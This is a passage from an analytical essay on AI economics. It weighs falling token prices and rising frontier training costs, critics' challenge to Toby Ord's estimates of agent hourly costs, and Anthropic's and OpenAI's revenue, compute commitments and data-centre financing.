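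Prices can also fall because sellers accept losses. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, suspects that the curve would be much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. But losses seem unlikely to explain most of the fall. If developers charged twice their running costs at the start of a three-year period and half their running costs at the end, that would account for a fourfold fall in price. A 13-fold annual fall compounds to about 2,200-fold over three years, so running costs would still have fallen about 550-fold, or roughly 8-fold a year. Companies that host open-weight models have less reason to sell at a loss for years, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a given score with those models still fell by more than 4-fold a year.

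A harder problem for the argument is that buyers' bills may not shrink. Gartner expects providers to keep part of the savings. It also says that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. If token prices fell by 90%, a task that used 5 times as many tokens would cost half as much, but one that used 30 times as many would cost three times as much. Zhu finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Some buyers presumably get better work for the money, and others could save by accepting the quality that earlier models offered.

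The case is therefore strong for capabilities that already exist. Airlines turned down Concorde because of its cost, but buyers are unlikely to abandon these capabilities for that reason, even if the price only halves each year. Sellers are less secure, because if the price of a task falls 13-fold in a year, a developer has to sell 13 times as many to keep its revenue level. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) presents cheaper tokens as a threat to the boom.

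## The case that rising frontier costs could still cause a stall

AI progress could stall even though existing models can be copied cheaply. Someone has to fund the next model, which costs several times as much as the last, before anyone knows what it will earn. British Airways got its Concordes almost free and flew them at a profit for years, but no manufacturer has built a successor.

Falling prices can even make the developer's position worse. Customers who expect a new capability to cost a tenth as much next year have a reason to wait. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier, so the developer has little time to charge a premium. If investors decide that a frontier model cannot earn back its cost in that time, they will stop paying for new ones.

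### What the newest models cost to train

In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the growth at 3.5-fold a year. Over four years, the cost would grow 33-fold at the older rate and 150-fold at the newer one. The estimates may also differ in method, so the gap between them is weak evidence that growth has sped up.

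Better chips have offset only a small part of the increase. Each year, developers use about 5 times as much computing power to train a frontier model, while a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much. The ratio implies that training costs grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to the measured rate.

### Whether the newest agents cost too much to use

A frontier model also has to be affordable to run on the hard tasks that set it apart from cheaper models. The usual measure of how hard a task an AI agent can handle is its time horizon, developed by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR gives agents software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person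 two hours, though the agent may need only minutes. Horizons grew from a few seconds for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to a few hours by late 2025.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. If both triple in a year, the agent costs the same fraction of a human wage as before. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, agents get more capable but less competitive with people.

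Ord could not answer the question from METR's total spending, because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving and often well past that point. He instead used a chart published with METR's GPT-5 results, which plots the horizon each model reaches against the amount METR lets it spend on a task. He read the chart in three steps.

1. At each point on a model's curve, he divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost.
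2. He found the point where the hourly cost is lowest, which he calls the sweet spot.
3. He found a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

At their most cost-effective task lengths, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer. Costs rose steeply towards each model's limit. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, or about $10 a task, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or $240 a task. A task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour.

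Ord sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use to lag increasingly behind METR's trend. He also lists serious weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covers few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a correlation. Some curves turn upwards at the end because the model did not submit its answer until the last moment. METR also estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of an older model, o1, so the real costs could be several times lower.

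Critics have since reanalyzed METR's records of individual tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, they took the tasks it completed that were close in length to its time horizon, and compared the token cost with the cost of paying a person. Current frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person, and that percentage has not risen as models have improved. The critics also calculated time horizons with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost. Under that cap, the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, much as it has without a cap.

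The two calculations differ because Ord's spending figure is the most a model may spend on any one task. METR's curve includes tasks of every length, so a model reaches a 1.6-hour horizon partly by completing some four-hour tasks, and the limit has to be high enough to cover those. Suppose a model costs $5 per hour of human work it replaces. A four-hour task then costs $20, and dividing that by the 1.6-hour horizon gives $12.50 an hour, two and a half times the true rate. The error in the real data is larger. GPT-5's median cost on the one- to two-hour tasks it completed was $1.29, while Ord's method needs a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The critics estimate that his method overstates hourly cost between 9-fold and 64-fold, depending on the model, which makes the trend unreliable too.

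Their own figure has a selection problem, since models tend to complete the tasks that are cheap for them. Counting failed attempts noticeably raises the cost for o1 and o3, whose failed attempts are also expensive, but still produces no upward trend. The 3% also leaves out the time people spend checking the work. If half of all attempts succeed and checking each one takes an engineer a tenth of the job's normal time, every success requires two attempts and two checks on average. That brings the total to 26% of the human cost, most of it for checking. This is still a large saving, and the critics have the better evidence on the trend. Ord commented on a draft of their work but appears not to have published a response.

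Denain, writing for Epoch AI, objects instead that Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out. Denain estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, which would cut even o3's $350 an hour to between $35 and $70 within a year.

Denain also answers Ord's argument that reinforcement learning, the newest way of improving models, has made them permanently expensive to run. In this method, developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Ord argues that it works mainly by teaching models to make use of longer outputs, which customers pay for at every use. He estimates from OpenAI's published charts for o1 that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Denain accepts that the gains come largely with longer outputs but doubts the estimate, because it is based on a few points from charts without numbers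 on one axis. Later researchers, working at a smaller scale, more than doubled the gain from a given increase in training by using a better algorithm.

### Whether revenue can keep up

If the newest models are cheap enough to use, the case for a stall depends on whether their sales can fund their successors. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Anthropic's part of that total is somewhat inflated relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

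Anthropic's largest expense is compute, the chips and data centres that AI companies rent or own. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. But *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarter-on-quarter revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It blamed expensive short-term compute contracts and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations, and it would have made a profit without that charge. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, which is small compared with the $5.4 billion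 increase over the previous quarter.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its operating loss was $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026), so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. But the loss grew only 8% over the quarter, so as a multiple of revenue it fell from about 1.5 to about 1.1.

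The simple projection in the table shows how much the outcome depends on revenue growth. It starts from Anthropic's annualized third-quarter figures and assumes compute spending keeps growing 4-fold a year. Revenue growth of 47% a quarter compounds to 4.7-fold a year, and half that quarterly rate compounds to 2.3-fold.

| Third quarter, at an annual rate | Compute spending | Revenue, growing 47% a quarter | Revenue, growing 23.5% a quarter |
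|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $40 billion | $68 billion | $68 billion |
| 2027 | $160 billion | $318 billion | $158 billion |
| 2028 | $640 billion | $1,483 billion | $368 billion |

At the slower rate, compute costs use up all of Anthropic's revenue within a year and exceed it by $272 billion the year after, even before salaries. The faster rate seems unlikely to last long, since You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is worth just under $200 billion a year.

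Anthropic would probably not let the gap get that wide. It would need less compute to serve customers if sales slowed. If it held compute spending at today's 59% of revenue, that spending would still grow 2.3-fold a year in the slower case. If chips kept improving at their recent pace, it would buy about 3.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, so progress would slow but be far from halting.

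However, Anthropic cannot cut back freely. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that it has committed to spend about $895 billion on compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due by the end of September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030. If revenue stopped growing now, the next year's payments would slightly exceed it. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year, so revenue has to rise by roughly 70% to match them. To cover any shortfall, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

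You and Bye think revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have not yet adopted the existing ones. That growth would help Anthropic meet its commitments. It would also let investors profit more easily from existing models without paying for another generation.

### Who pays for the data centres

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so cloud companies put up much of the money. Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing about 23%. On those trends, spending overtakes cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and any further increase would have to come from savings, loans or new shares. Microsoft's cash flow would cover its own spending until 2028 on the same trends. Amazon's free cash flow,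 the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). All five companies remain profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life.

The size of the economy may be a harder limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. For a few years, they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. After that, the industry has to grow as fast as they do. Quadrupling compute every year while chips improve by 49% a year means multiplying capital spending by about 2.7 each year. At that rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of today's US GDP. Only much faster economic growth could support that.

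Financial analysts do not expect anything close to that. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows an average forecast of $777 billion in capital spending by the large cloud companies in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then almost no growth until 2030. If spending stayed flat, AI would still progress, because companies would keep adding chips, each generation of chips would be better, and researchers could train new models with the compute they had. But the rapid growth in compute that has driven much of the progress so far would end.

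Lenders have been more willing than these totals might suggest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annual revenue rate was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for Google-designed chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Broadcom, a chip company that benefits from the sales, guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google backs the rent on the data centres. The study concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

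The evidence is good for 2026, since lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue surged. It is weaker for a downturn, because lenders supplied only $4.5 billion of the chip debt without a guarantee and charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. A slump that left Anthropic unable to pay would probably also hurt Broadcom's chip sales and Google's cloud business, although both companies have other income.

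### How far the comparison with reactors holds

Epoch AI's finance page puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, slightly more than the two Vogtle reactors cost. Running it costs only $0.9 billion a year, so the owner spends most of the money before the first sale, as with a reactor. Much of that money is borrowed, and some of Anthropic's commitments run until 2045. If its customers stopped buying more, an AI company would have the same kind of problem as a utility that overestimated electricity demand in 1970.

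Data centres are much faster to build than reactors, though. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years, so builders need to forecast demand only that far ahead. At 8% interest, borrowing over two years adds about 4% to the cost, whereas interest made up 45% of the debt on the fifteen-year reactor in the earlier example. Lenders can also limit their losses if a project stops by releasing money in stages, as they are doing for Anthropic's chips, which they are paying for in about 16 instalments as the equipment arrives. And unlike a half-built reactor, which earns nothing, chips that a developer no longer needs for training can run existing models for paying customers.

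Data centres also wear out faster than reactors. Epoch AI estimates that the gigawatt site costs about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. At the recent rate of improvement, a dollar spent on chips in three years will buy 3.3 times as much computing power as a dollar spent today. That hurts lenders whose security is the old chips, although it helps whoever pays for the next model. Scarcity protected these lenders in 2026, when the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%.

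A pause in AI spending should also be easier to reverse than the pause in US reactor building, which left the industry with few experienced workers. Chipmakers would probably keep their factories and skilled staff even if nobody paid for a larger training run, because they would still have customers who wanted to run existing models.
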